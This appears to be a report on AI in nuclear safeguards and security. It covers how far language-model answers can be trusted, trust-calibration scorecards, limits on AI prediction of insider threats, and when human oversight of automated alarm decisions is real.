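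A language model's errors can be hard to spot because they are as well written as its correct answers. Most people can see that an object detector has made a mistake when it draws a box around a tree. But a language model can write "Article 9 requires ten days' notice" in the same confident style whether or not the agreement has an Article 9. Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models' answers are, and that they judged accuracy better when the answers included words of uncertainty.

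Chance also affects a language model's answers. The model builds an answer one word or word fragment at a time, and most products choose each one partly at random from the likely candidates. The same question about the same report can therefore produce "consistent" in the morning and "no evidence of notice" in the afternoon. If the model caught the missing notice 70% of the time, a manager who tried it three times would have a 34% chance of seeing it succeed every time. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, presents practical ways to estimate an answer's uncertainty, with nuclear questions as examples. Users without such software can ask the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. Agreement proves little, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

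No single accuracy figure covers all this. LLNL, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, took part in a large project that assesses language models separately on dimensions such as fairness and privacy. Accuracy also depends on the task. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) tested models on the knowledge needed to write a licence amendment request, a nuclear plant's application to change the terms of its licence. None of the models below the most advanced class scored above 60% for comprehension. Further training significantly improved one model's drafts, but letting a model look up relevant documents, a common remedy for invented facts, did not. These results concern licensing, and the most advanced models may do much better, so 60% isn't a reliable figure for site-visit reports, although a safeguards office has no better one unless it has run its own test.

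### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

The Trust Calibration Maturity Model, developed at Sandia and published in 2025, is a way to report how much is known about a tool. An expert scores the tool from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions, for one kind of user and one task. To reach a level, the tool must meet all of that level's requirements.

The developers worked through two examples. In one, a nonproliferation analyst checking reports against agreements asks ChatGPT (running GPT-4) questions about nuclear science. In the other, a seismologist uses a set of models called PhaseNet to pick out earthquake waves in recordings from Italy.

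| Dimension | What the score reflects | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | How well somebody has measured accuracy on this task | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness quantification | Whether somebody has measured uneven errors and the effect of changed conditions | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | How far users can find out how outputs arise | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Protection against misuse, tampering and leaks | 2 | 1 |
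| Usability | Whether the intended users can work with it | 3 | 1 |

Level 3 for performance requires tests on the task itself, and hardly any were available for ChatGPT. It stood 7th in a public ranking of chatbots and 32nd on a general science test, but the one public set of nuclear questions the developers mention has only 100. Seismologists can expect PhaseNet to find about 80% of the waves, give or take five percentage points, while an analyst using ChatGPT had no such figure. GPT-4 is now an old model and these scores don't describe its successors, but a newer model would still need a test on nuclear questions to reach level 3.

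The performance score measures the evidence about a model's accuracy, but it is easy to misread as a measure of accuracy itself. If an agency tested a model on 500 site-visit reports and found that it overlooked most missing notices, the score could go up even though the analyst would now have good reason to rely on the model less. Anyone who shows users a maturity score should therefore put the test result beside it.

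The security score depends on both the model and where it runs. At level 2, a tool has some safeguards, but users may not know the details and their questions may not stay confidential. Level 3 requires confidentiality, protection by trusted parties and known sources of training data. ChatGPT scored 2 partly because users' questions go to OpenAI. An agency that ran the same model on its own computers would avoid that problem, but it still might not know what the training data contained.

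The transparency score is less useful to a non-specialist. ChatGPT can explain its answers afterwards, but it scored 1 because users cannot inspect its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Access to the weights wouldn't help an analyst with the missing notice. Steinmetz's poster, *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems*, has an earlier version of the scale that suits such users better. Its levels run from "black box" to a coarse, a useful and then an accurate mental model, meaning the user's own idea of how the tool behaves. An analyst who has learned that the model handles quantities well but handles notices badly has a useful mental model, even without access to the weights.

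There is no evidence yet that the scores change how anyone trusts or uses a tool. The developers demonstrated the scoring but did not test it on users. They acknowledge that some criteria are subjective, so two experts might score the same tool differently. The closest evidence comes from a similar scorecard that other researchers have tested on security staff.

### A scorecard tested on security staff

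The Multisource AI Scorecard Table adapts the US intelligence community's standards for written analysis to software. Raters score a tool from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on each of nine criteria, such as how well it identifies its sources, expresses uncertainty, considers alternatives and explains its logic. The total can range from 9 to 36.

For *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) built two simulated tools, each in a full version designed to score high on the table and a basic version designed to score low. One tool compared a face with an identity photograph. Half of the 146 airport security officers in the study used each version, and all of them judged each pair of faces themselves before seeing the software's judgement. The other tool grouped and summarised news reports using BERT, an early language model that doesn't hold a conversation.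 Twenty-three intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security used it to look for a terrorist plot in a fictional city and write a 250-word report.

| | Faces, full version | Faces, basic version | News, full version | News, basic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Rating for the "accuracy" criterion | 2.82 | 2.42 | 3.18 | 1.92 |
| Trust questionnaire | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
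| Participants' performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 2.82 out of 5 | 3.33 out of 5 |
| Average response time | 13.3 seconds | 11.3 seconds | 274 seconds | 214 seconds |

The ratings distinguished the full versions from the basic ones on all nine criteria for faces and six for news. Higher scorecard totals also went with greater trust, accounting for 31% to 37% of the variation in officers' trust, depending on the questionnaire, and about 60% in analysts'. Some of that link may come from general goodwill, because the same people filled in all the forms in one sitting.

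But the ratings did not match performance. Neither difference in performance was statistically significant, and the analysts with the full version did slightly worse on average. The officers took significantly longer with the full version, spending two extra seconds per face with no clear gain.

The most troubling result is that participants rated the full version of each tool as more accurate, even though both versions used the same algorithms. The full face-matching tool displayed a confidence level and details of how it worked, and users apparently took these as signs of better answers. Nobody had told the officers how the algorithm performed in tests. It had been right 95% of the time on its development data, but only about 56% of the time on the difficult faces used in much of the experiment. A nuclear site manager who bought such a tool for the gate because of the 95% figure, or a high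 scorecard total, could be badly wrong about how well it would work.

Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether trust matched the tools' performance. The scorecard is useful as a checklist of what a supplier should disclose, but managers cannot use it to judge whether disclosure will help staff make better decisions. A scorecard that raises trust in a poor tool could do harm. Because of who took part, this is the most relevant evidence available for gate staff and analysts, but the news experiment had only 11 or 12 people per version, too few to detect a moderate effect on their reports.

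### Saying what the model is unsure about

*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reviews research on how foundation models should express uncertainty to analysts. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, including language models, that developers adapt to many tasks.

A model should give the reason for its uncertainty, because the analyst needs the reason to decide what to do next. Suppose a model is checking a report of a site visit. If the visitors wrote "about a dozen cylinders", more reading won't make the number exact, so the analyst has to ask them or accept the doubt. If the model lacks the annex that lists notifications, somebody can fetch it. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. If the model reports "62% confident" in both cases, the analyst can't tell which kind it is.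 When the quantities match but the annex is missing, a helpful answer would be: "The quantities match. I found no record of notice, and I have not seen the notification annex."

Wording and layout also matter. People respond differently to "I am certain" and "it is certain", depending on how expert they think the speaker is. In one experiment that Dreslin and Baweja cite, intelligence analysts were slightly more sensitive to probabilities expressed in words than in graphics, but they were inconsistent whichever format they saw. The size and prominence of a display can affect trust, and a simple display can be more useful than an elaborate one. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration Through Visualization*, by Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues, explores designs for marking uncertainty in summaries for intelligence analysts.

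In a study of medical data included in the review, software highlighted cases on which experts were likely to disagree and presented arguments for the competing answers. Experts then reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases, though how accurately they corrected the software depended on how relevant its arguments were. This use of uncertainty could also suit safeguards. For example, a model could present the arguments for and against counting a cylinder's move for repainting as removal from the store.

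This advice rests on research in other fields. Dreslin and Baweja propose to interview analysts at four national laboratories about real examples of model output, but in July 2025 the study was still awaiting ethical approval. The interviews would show what analysts prefer, which can differ from what helps them. Measuring what helps them requires an experiment in which some of the model's answers are false.

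### Measuring whether people believe the right answers

*Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, suggests scoring such an experiment with signal detection theory to compare people's trust in a language model with the model's trustworthiness. The calculation is the same as for alarms, except that a true answer replaces a real threat, and believing the answer replaces judging the alarm to be a threat. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well people tell true answers from false ones. Response bias (c) measures how readily they believe answers, and a negative value means they lean towards believing.

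In an invented example, three analysts each judge 200 of a model's answers about site-visit reports. Of the 200 answers, 160 are true and 40 are false.

| Analyst | True answers believed | False answers believed | Judgements correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 152 (95%) | 30 (75%) | 81% | 0.97 | −1.16 |
| Suspicious | 40 (25%) | 2 (5%) | 39% | 0.97 | +1.16 |
| Checks the source | 128 (80%) | 8 (20%) | 80% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

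For the trusting analyst, d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.75) = 1.64 − 0.67 = 0.97. This analyst judges slightly more answers correctly than the one who checks the source. But believing every answer would score 80%, because 80% of the answers are true. Of the answers the trusting analyst passes on to a superior, about one in six are false (30 out of 182), compared with about one in 17 (8 out of 136) for the analyst who checks.

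The suspicious analyst is no better at spotting errors than the trusting one. The suspicious analyst believes few false answers only because they believe few answers at all, so they would get little benefit from the model. A questionnaire would show that one analyst trusts the model far more than the other, but not that they are equally poor judges of it.

The measure needs some adjustment for safeguards work. Testers should score false "consistent" and false "inconsistent" answers separately, because believing the first could hide a breach, while believing the second leads to an awkward letter. They also have to break long answers into claims that are either true or false. Omissions are harder to handle, because an analyst who believed both facts in the model's answer about the cylinders would score two hits and still overlook the missing notice. Testers therefore have to ask about the conclusion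 as well as the facts.

The paper proposes this method, but its abstract mentions no results from users, so nobody can yet say which of the three invented analysts a typical inspector resembles.

### What training can and cannot do

Training can correct a misunderstanding of what a tool displays, but someone needs to check that it has. In pilot tests of Salehi and colleagues' news tool, people thought that large bubbles on a chart marked important topics, when they marked frequent ones. The researchers explained this in an introductory video and quizzed participants on the video, but never confirmed that participants understood the bubbles. The researchers suspect that some of the analysts were still confused.

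Telling people that a model makes mistakes is easier, but it may turn someone like the trusting analyst into someone like the suspicious one. To get better at telling true answers from false ones, people need a way to check them, such as a link to the paragraph that supports each claim, and practice with answers that they later learn were true or false. The airport screeners were good at finding bombs the detector had missed, and they had practised with feedback just before the test, but the experiment had no group without practice for comparison.

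In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) report that early errors left people with a lasting distrust of a language model, even though it was accurate later. They conclude that attempts to repair trust may work best when a model is already reasonably good. This is a reason to wait until a model works well before introducing it to staff, rather than relying on training to make up for its errors.

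People who say they have lost trust in an AI tool may still accept its answers. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found that reliance does not always fall as far as stated trust. The evidence for a general rule is thin, because only one of the six studies deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next. Even so, it makes a trainee's stated scepticism a poor test of whether a course has worked.

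A better test would use old site-visit reports with known answers, some with planted breaches, and compare trainees' sensitivity and bias before and after the course. The office would have to repeat the test when the supplier replaced the model, because staff who had learned that the old model overlooked missing notices might look for the wrong errors in the new one.

Training cannot replace test results that nobody has produced, and even a trained analyst cannot notice what a model's summary omits without reading the original report. If the report takes an hour to read and the summary takes five minutes, an analyst who reads both has saved no time. The manager has to decide which reports analysts must still read in full and schedule time for it. Otherwise, analysts with a day's worth of summaries to clear will stop opening the reports, however well they remember their training.

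## Can AI help judge whether an employee is a threat?

Nobody can test software meant to identify dangerous employees the way an office can test a language model on old site-visit reports. Somebody knows which of those reports contain a breach, but there are too few known insider threats to test the software on.

Sites have good reason to want such software. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material in which investigators know what happened. The other thefts were of bulk material that no one noticed was missing, so Bunn and Sagan suspect insiders there too. In *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, Bunn (2017) calls insiders the most serious threat to nuclear facilities, although major incidents are rare. His most recent example is from the Doel-4 reactor in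 Belgium in 2014.

### Too few cases to learn from

The IAEA counted 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use, and that figure includes incidents involving outsiders. Nuclear Engineering International reports that confirmed cases are mostly opportunistic and typically involve small quantities.

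To show with 95% confidence that a tool detects at least 99% of insiders, testers would need to try it on 299 real insiders, and it would have to detect all of them (0.99 to the power of 299 is about 0.05). Even if an insider had been behind all 359 incidents, only 60 would be left for training the tool, spread over 33 years. Developers therefore have to use substitutes, such as volunteers acting out a theft, and a tool that does well on substitutes may not detect real insiders as well.

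### Six kinds of tool

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) sort the available and experimental tools into six categories. They wrote the report at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the US Office of International Nuclear Security.

| Category | Question the tool answers | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and documents | Is this the person they claim to be, and is the document genuine? | Vetting staff, who confirm the result |
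| Trustworthiness | Does this person's background contain a specific concern? How risky is the person overall? | An adjudicator, the official who judges whether someone is fit for access |
| Behaviour | Is this movement, entry or computer activity unusual for this person or place? | Security or cybersecurity staff, who investigate |
| Impairment | Does this person show signs of fatigue, alcohol or drugs? | Fitness-for-duty staff, with medical reviewers |
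| Access and patrols | May this person enter? Does this scan show a prohibited item? Is something unusual happening here? | Guards and alarm-station staff, though the system may act first |
| Material accounting | Do these transactions differ from the facility's normal pattern? | Material accountants, then investigators |

Unlike the other tools, access tools such as face-recognition gates let people in or keep them out before anyone reviews the decision. Baweja and colleagues therefore ask for continuous human oversight and a backup way to check identity.

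Behaviour tools also supply evidence for judgements about fitness for duty, which in turn inform decisions about trustworthiness. If a camera mistook the effects of a medicine for drowsiness, that error could later raise the employee's risk score, and the adjudicator might never know that the increase came from a camera.

Most of the report's examples come from outside the nuclear field. Airbnb scores guests for the risk of property damage, and lenders use machine learning to score borrowers. The closest government example is the US continuous vetting programme, which automatically checks the records of people with security clearances for new concerns.

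### Why AI should not predict insiders

Baweja and colleagues write that AI systems "should not be used for prediction of insider threat", regardless of where a site uses them. Their reasons are that insider attacks are rare, data on them are sparse, and a false accusation does severe harm.

Suppose a company has 10,000 staff and one of them is an insider. A tool correctly classifies 99% of insiders and 99% of everyone else. It will probably flag the insider, but it will also flag 1% of the other 9,999, or about 100 innocent people. The chance that any one flag is right is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 99.99), or about 1%.

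| Insiders detected | Innocent people cleared | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 99% | 99% | 100 | 1% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 1 | 50% |

For a flag to be right even half the time, the tool could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000. Testers could in principle check that rate, since there are plenty of innocent employees, but they still couldn't check what share of real threats the tool detects.

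A supporter of prediction could reply that a flag is still useful even if it means only a 1% chance that the person is a threat. The flag has raised the odds about a hundredfold, and investigating 101 people is much easier than investigating 10,000. Doctors screen for rare diseases this way and expect most positive results to be false.

But companies have no test for an employee's intentions comparable to the biopsy that doctors can use after a positive screening result. An investigator who looks closely at 101 people will find that many of them have debts, quarrels or odd working hours, and finding nothing wouldn't prove that a person is harmless. The company would have to leave about 100 innocent people under suspicion or clear people without much basis. A reviewer who cleared all 101 would be right 99% of the time but would miss the insider.

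Repeating the check makes the problem of false flags worse. If the company ran the tool every year and its errors were independent, about 960 innocent people would be flagged at least once over ten years. If the errors came from stable features of people's lives, the tool would flag the same 100 innocent people every year. If a behaviour tool with the same error rate assessed everyone daily, it would produce about 100 false flags a day.

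Assuming even 99% accuracy is generous. Baweja and colleagues cite an algorithm that achieved 99%, but its task was to detect signs of weapons-related activity in a computer replica of a research reactor, not to judge employees.

The report does not apply its own rule consistently. One of its trustworthiness tools, which it classifies as "predictive/scoring", combines criminal, financial and employment records into a score for how likely someone is to be "of concern". Baweja and colleagues see some promise in this tool because lenders have had success with similar scores. But lenders can check whether low scorers default more often, because many borrowers default, and a nuclear site can't check its scores this way.

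Baweja and colleagues would allow such scores only as information for a professional evaluator, and they concede that the scores may never perform well enough to use. That safeguard seems too weak, because an adjudicator who sees "risk: 87" will read it as a prediction even if the manual calls it something else. If applied consistently, the rule would exclude overall risk scores until someone shows that they measure what they are supposed to measure.

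### Facts that someone can check

The case for using AI is stronger when a person can verify what it finds. Baweja and colleagues note that a tool that finds specific issues in someone's background is much easier to evaluate than one that scores trustworthiness, because each finding is either right or wrong.

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 employees have a criminal conviction that they didn't disclose. A tool that is 99% accurate at matching people to court records would find 198 of them and wrongly match 98 other employees, so about two-thirds of its flags would be right. That is far higher than the 1% for insiders, because undisclosed convictions are much more common. A vetting officer can also check each flag by comparing the court file with the employee's date of birth and address, which clears the 98 wrongly matched people.

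Even when a match is correct, the adjudicator must still judge what it means. A bankruptcy may have followed a divorce or a child's illness, and most bankrupt people never steal anything. If the tool flags nothing, that is only weak evidence that an employee is not a threat, since the tool can search only the records it has. Officers may also overlook more when the tool has found nothing, as people did in Sandia's letter experiments.

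In material accounting, a tool can learn a facility's usual transactions and flag those that differ. It might detect a single large discrepancy or a pattern of small ones that an accountant would struggle to see in a large database. The accountant can then check the paperwork or have someone weigh the container again. No employee has to come under suspicion unless these checks fail to explain the discrepancy, and many discrepancies will turn out to be typing errors or changes in production.

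Starting from a confirmed loss also gives investigators a much higher base rate. Suppose only five people had access to the missing material and one of them took it. A clue that multiplies the odds by ten would raise the probability that a particular one of the five is the thief from 20% to 71%. If one employee in a workforce of 10,000 were a threat, the same clue about a random employee would raise the probability from 0.01% to 0.1%.

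Accounting tools also need examples of theft, which are scarce. The IAEA has used machine learning to create realistic but artificial accounting data for researchers and for training. These data help people practise and compare methods, but they can contain only the kinds of theft that somebody thought to simulate.

### Learning the rhythms of a reactor

Sandia and the University of Texas tested whether software could find anomalies in access data at the university's research reactor in Austin. They used commercial tools based mainly on neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. The tools analysed signals already being collected from the building's badge readers, door switches and motion sensors.

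*Phase I Closeout Report* (Williams, Abbott and Charlton, 2020) describes the first phase as a proof of concept. *A New Approach to Insider Threat Detection & Mitigation for Critical Infrastructure* (Williams, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) adds later data, bringing the total to about 135,000 access records and 6,900 intrusion-sensor records, recorded between October 2019 and September 2023. One tool processed the first three data sets, and a second tool processed the fourth.

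People's movements were more regular than the researchers had expected at a teaching facility. Operations and administrative staff arrived within narrow time windows. Arrival times for students and faculty varied widely. But in the first phase, the researchers plotted four students' arrivals separately, and each student was more regular than students as a group. For such people, their own past arrivals would be a clearer baseline than the group's.

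A baseline also has to change when the workplace does. The first data set ended in March 2020 and the second covered the early months of COVID-19 restrictions, when working patterns changed for reasons unrelated to security. In *Results from Invoking Artificial Neural Networks to Measure Insider Threat Detection*, Williams, Bays and colleagues say that a central problem is distinguishing malicious intent from natural changes in an organisation.

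The researchers also staged several insider scenarios. Both tools caught the simplest attempts at unauthorised entry, which an ordinary access-control system should also stop. Results for subtler scenarios varied with the tool and the data set, and Williams and colleagues conclude that detecting some of them would require more sources of data.

The 2023 paper argues that learning natural changes in routine reduces false positives, but it gives no false-positive rate, so a site can't tell how much work the tool would create. If 200 staff each work 250 days a year, wrongly flagging 1% of them each day would mean 500 investigations a year. The evidence comes from one university reactor, so it is also weak evidence about power plants, where routine work may be more regular but a refuelling shutdown can bring in many temporary workers.

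ReconaSense, the supplier of the first tool, claimed that its software stops attacks before they happen. The study supports the more modest claim that software can learn when and where people usually go and flag some departures from that pattern. Williams and colleagues say that a single deviation does not show a growing threat, though it may deserve investigation. They compare it to one high blood-pressure reading, which a doctor would consider alongside other signs.

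An anomaly can be innocent, as the researchers' own example shows. Jane, an imaginary undergraduate who works at the reactor, accepts her adviser's invitation to observe a research project in a part of the building that is new to her. She visits several times during her normal hours, but neither she nor her adviser tells security. The sensors register the visits as a departure from her routine, and her "risk significance" goes up in the researchers' framework.

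A security officer can find out whether anyone approved Jane's visits by phoning the adviser. The officer would probably discover that the access list was out of date, which is worth fixing. It is much harder to judge whether Jane is a threat, and the officer can't do that from her badge records. An alert about Jane should therefore show the unexpected entries and prompt the officer to check whether anyone approved them, without giving her a risk level.

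### What the reviewer sees first

A reviewer needs to see which records or events caused a flag, where they came from, and what the software inferred from them. Baweja and colleagues ask for a clear separation between observed behaviour and inference. "Entered room B four times this month; no earlier entries" is an observation, while "possible surveillance" is an inference that could bias how the reviewer interprets everything that follows. The reviewer should also see what information is missing, such as employment records from another country, and how often similar flags have proved wrong.

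A risk score can change how someone interprets the same facts. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from a number they have seen and don't adjust far enough from it. An adjudicator who sees a risk score of 87 and then reads about a large debt may find the debt alarming, but might have found it unremarkable after seeing a score of 12.

Anchoring can also lead the adjudicator to count the same fact twice. Suppose the debt doubles the odds that someone is a concern, and the software has already included it in the score. If the adjudicator treats the debt as separate confirmation and doubles the odds again, the debt will have quadrupled them. To avoid this, the adjudicator has to know what went into the score.

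Sites could reduce anchoring by having the adjudicator read the records and write down a provisional judgement before seeing the software's output. The airport officers in Salehi and colleagues' face-matching study judged each pair of faces before seeing the software's result. Working in this order takes longer and saves little reading, so it suits decisions about someone's job better than a first search through thousands of records.

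When reviewers disagree with the software, they should record its output, the evidence they consulted, their decision and their reasons. Baweja and colleagues recommend this for identity checks. They would record every decision but require a rationale only when the reviewer departs from the system's recommendation. This gives a tired reviewer an incentive to accept a flag, since accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation. Requiring a short reason for either choice would remove that incentive.

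The site could also use these records to check both the tool and its reviewers. If reviewers reject 95 of 100 flags because the software matched the wrong person, the site should fix the matching or stop using it. If they accept all 100 with nearly identical reasons, a supervisor should check whether they are reading the evidence.

### How an employee can contest a flag

To protect employees, Baweja and colleagues say that medical professionals should review signs of impairment, a second method should confirm them, and the employee should receive a suitable explanation. Their report does not include an appeal procedure, so a site would have to design one.

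The employee first needs to know what the site believes about them. Someone wrongly linked to a conviction can then produce identity documents, and Jane the invitation from her adviser. Nobody can usefully dispute a numerical trustworthiness score, which is another reason to base decisions on specific facts.

Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal and have the authority to overturn the decision. The site must then correct every copy of the record. If it restores Jane's access but leaves the alert in a database used in next year's review, the same mistake may count against her again.

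Security sometimes justifies a delay in telling an employee about an investigation, because a real insider who knew could destroy evidence. A site could postpone notice for a fixed period if an independent official agrees, then explain the case to the employee. Secrecy is harder to justify when a flag already affects someone's pay or access, because the employee knows that something has happened.

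### Errors that fall on some people more than others

A tool can be accurate overall but wrongly flag one group much more often than another. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 employees have lived in the country all their lives and 1,000 moved there as adults. The tool wrongly flags 1% of the first group but 5% of the second, because it often fails to match foreign records. It will flag 90 innocent people in the first group and 50 in the second. The newcomers are 10% of the workforce but receive 36% of the false flags, even though the tool classifies 98.6% of innocent employees correctly.

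The site can measure this difference without knowing who the insiders are, because nearly everyone is innocent. It should compare false flags across groups before buying the tool and while using it. For access control, Baweja and colleagues recommend suspending a system if tests show disparities. They also warn that behaviour tools may flag cultural differences or neurodivergent behaviour as suspicious, and suggest that reviewers with varied backgrounds examine alerts together.

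People's existing methods are biased too. HSToday's *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion in Nuclear Security Culture* argues that individual biases can affect whom staff at nuclear facilities report. Sandia's *A New Approach to Insider Threat Detection & Mitigation* (Williams, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) presents access patterns as an alternative that depends less on psychological judgements about individuals. Badge data could help reduce bias, since a door records everyone in the same way. But a parent who often leaves to collect a sick child has a less regular pattern than a colleague without children, and a tool that treats irregularity as risk will flag the parent more often.

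### Privacy and the willingness to speak up

Williams and colleagues protected privacy in their study by analysing anonymised data on groups of staff. They note that a working system would identify individuals, so this protection would not carry over to routine use.

They also see an advantage in using data that a facility already collects, and suggest adding camera footage and readings from personal radiation dosimeters. Reusing data saves money but changes its purpose. Employees wear dosimeters to protect their health, and some might become less willing to wear them if the readings could also put their wearers under suspicion. Baweja and colleagues recommend strict limits on such new uses, with health information kept apart from personnel records and material-accounting data used only for accounting.

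Monitoring can also help managers retaliate. A supervisor could search for anomalies in the records of an employee who has complained about safety, and would probably find some if they looked long enough. Baweja and colleagues call for access restrictions, audit logs and independent oversight of how staff use the system. The overseer should look for repeated searches on one person, especially soon after that person raises a concern.

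Insider programmes still depend heavily on people who report worries about colleagues or ask for help with their own debts or drinking. If staff believe that every report permanently raises somebody's risk score, they may keep quiet about a friend who needs help. Some may also assume that the software will notice a problem without them. But a reluctant colleague might be more willing to speak up if a report led to a fair review and didn't decide the outcome by itself. Baweja and colleagues offer no measurements of how the software affects reporting.

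Even a small deterrent to reporting could cancel out a tool's benefit. Suppose staff reports reveal 10 serious problems a year. If monitoring discouraged one report in five, at random, the site would miss two of those problems. The tool would help overall only if it found more than two serious problems a year that nobody would have reported. A site could count reports and requests for help before and after introducing the tool, though a fall might mean that there were fewer problems, not that staff were discouraged from reporting them. An anonymous survey asking staff whether they had held back a concern, and why, would help to show which explanation was right.

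## Which decisions can be left to a machine, and when is human oversight real?

An official can take a week to judge whether an employee is fit for access, while an alarm-station operator has about a minute to make a decision. Filters like Deliberate Motion Analytics also discard thousands of events without an operator seeing them. Whether a person makes every security decision, as a site's manual may say, therefore depends on which parts of the work the software does.

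### The stages of one alarm

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the lowest degree, the person does everything. At higher degrees, the software suggests an action, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person objects in time. At the highest degree, it acts without asking or telling anyone.

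Moussa, Solodov and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human Interaction with Automation*, applied the four stages to the security of radioactive sources. They see the most potential for automation in anomaly detection, alarm-station monitoring and alarm assessment. They also distinguish a person "in the loop", who makes the final decision, from one "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene, and one "out of the loop", who cannot intervene.

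Suppose a radar picks up movement near a fence at 2 a.m. The last column of the table is a judgement about what would be reasonable, assuming the software has done well in tests at the site.

| Stage | What the operator does unaided | What software could do | Reasonable degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Turns a camera towards the zone | Turn the camera and replay the seconds before the alarm | High, because a camera that turned the wrong way can turn back |
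| Analysing | Works out whether a person, a deer or rain caused the alarm | Label the cause and discard harmless events | High for weather; a label only for anything that might be a person |
| Choosing | Dismisses the alarm, keeps watching or calls the guards | Recommend one of these | Low: the operator decides |
| Acting | Radios the guards | Send the guards the zone and picture, or lock doors | High for messages; low for anything that could trap or hurt someone |

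When a filter at the analysis stage discards an event as rain, the operator never gets to choose a response, so discarding the event is in effect a decision to do nothing. Operators are out of the loop for that event, even if they are in the loop according to the manual. This can be acceptable, since no operator could assess 5,000 rain alarms in a day. But the site can then oversee those events only by testing the filter beforehand and checking some of the discarded events afterwards.

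Automating an action makes most sense if people can reverse it. In the earlier example of a route with twelve minutes of delay, guards called at minute six arrived two minutes too late. If the software had sent them towards the zone at once, while the operator was still checking the video, they would have arrived with four minutes to spare. The operator could have recalled them if the video showed only a fox. However, at a site with 80 harmless alarms a day, the guards would set out 80 times, so this works only where alarms are few.

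Some experimental evidence supports treating the stages differently. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes a simulated control task in which 30 people worked with various degrees of automation. They benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only in normal conditions. When the automation failed, people who had not been performing the actions themselves recovered less well. Operators who had always let software call the guards might be similarly slow to respond if it failed.

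Jamieson and Skraaning warn that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. Such models are therefore more useful for identifying who makes each decision than for predicting how well a shift team will perform.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate. At a perimeter, software might handle alarms caused by rain and birds, leaving the operator to assess a shape in the fog or a contractor in the wrong place. The operator must then judge these harder cases without the practice the easy ones gave.

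Bainbridge was writing about process industries, such as chemical plants, where operators must take over when automatic control fails. Their physical skills deteriorate without use, and they recall knowledge less efficiently if they seldom use it. When they take over, they also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Similarly, an alarm-station operator who looks at the screens only when the software reports low confidence may not know that a work crew is out by the north fence, or that one camera has been misting up since midnight.

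Assigning a person to watch an automated system doesn't ensure effective oversight. Bainbridge cites research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

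Bainbridge also pointed out a contradiction in asking people to check a computer that a company installed because it makes better decisions than they do. She called this "an impossible task". If the computer processes more information than a person can, and faster, the person cannot check each step and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If the company doesn't trust human judgement on the task, it is unclear why the person's view should prevail.

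Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to alarm stations. Operators there don't steer a continuous process, and sensors alert them to events, so the half-hour limit on attention matters most for staff who watch camera screens without alarms. Her paper also relies on other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own. But it gives a good reason to doubt that a site can automate most of the work, cut training and still count on the operator in an emergency. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene.

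One of Bainbridge's remedies is to let operators work by hand for a short period in each shift. In an alarm station, for an hour, they could assess each alarm before seeing the software's label. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, suggests what he calls a wild idea, in which a language model gives operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them active. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures because operators would stop trusting the system, so deliberately bad advice should be given only in a simulator.

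### Five conditions for real oversight

Bye also asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" A person's approval protects a site only if the person could have noticed a mistake and stopped it. That requires enough time, information that doesn't depend on the software's interpretation, the competence to do the task, the authority to refuse, and no penalty for a refusal that was reasonable at the time.

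An operator's screen might show "Intruder, zone 14, 91%" above a small still picture, with one button to approve sending armed guards and another to reject it. If the operator doesn't answer within ten seconds, the system records a late response.

| Condition | What the operator has | What would meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Ten seconds | Time to watch the recording, even when other alarms are waiting |
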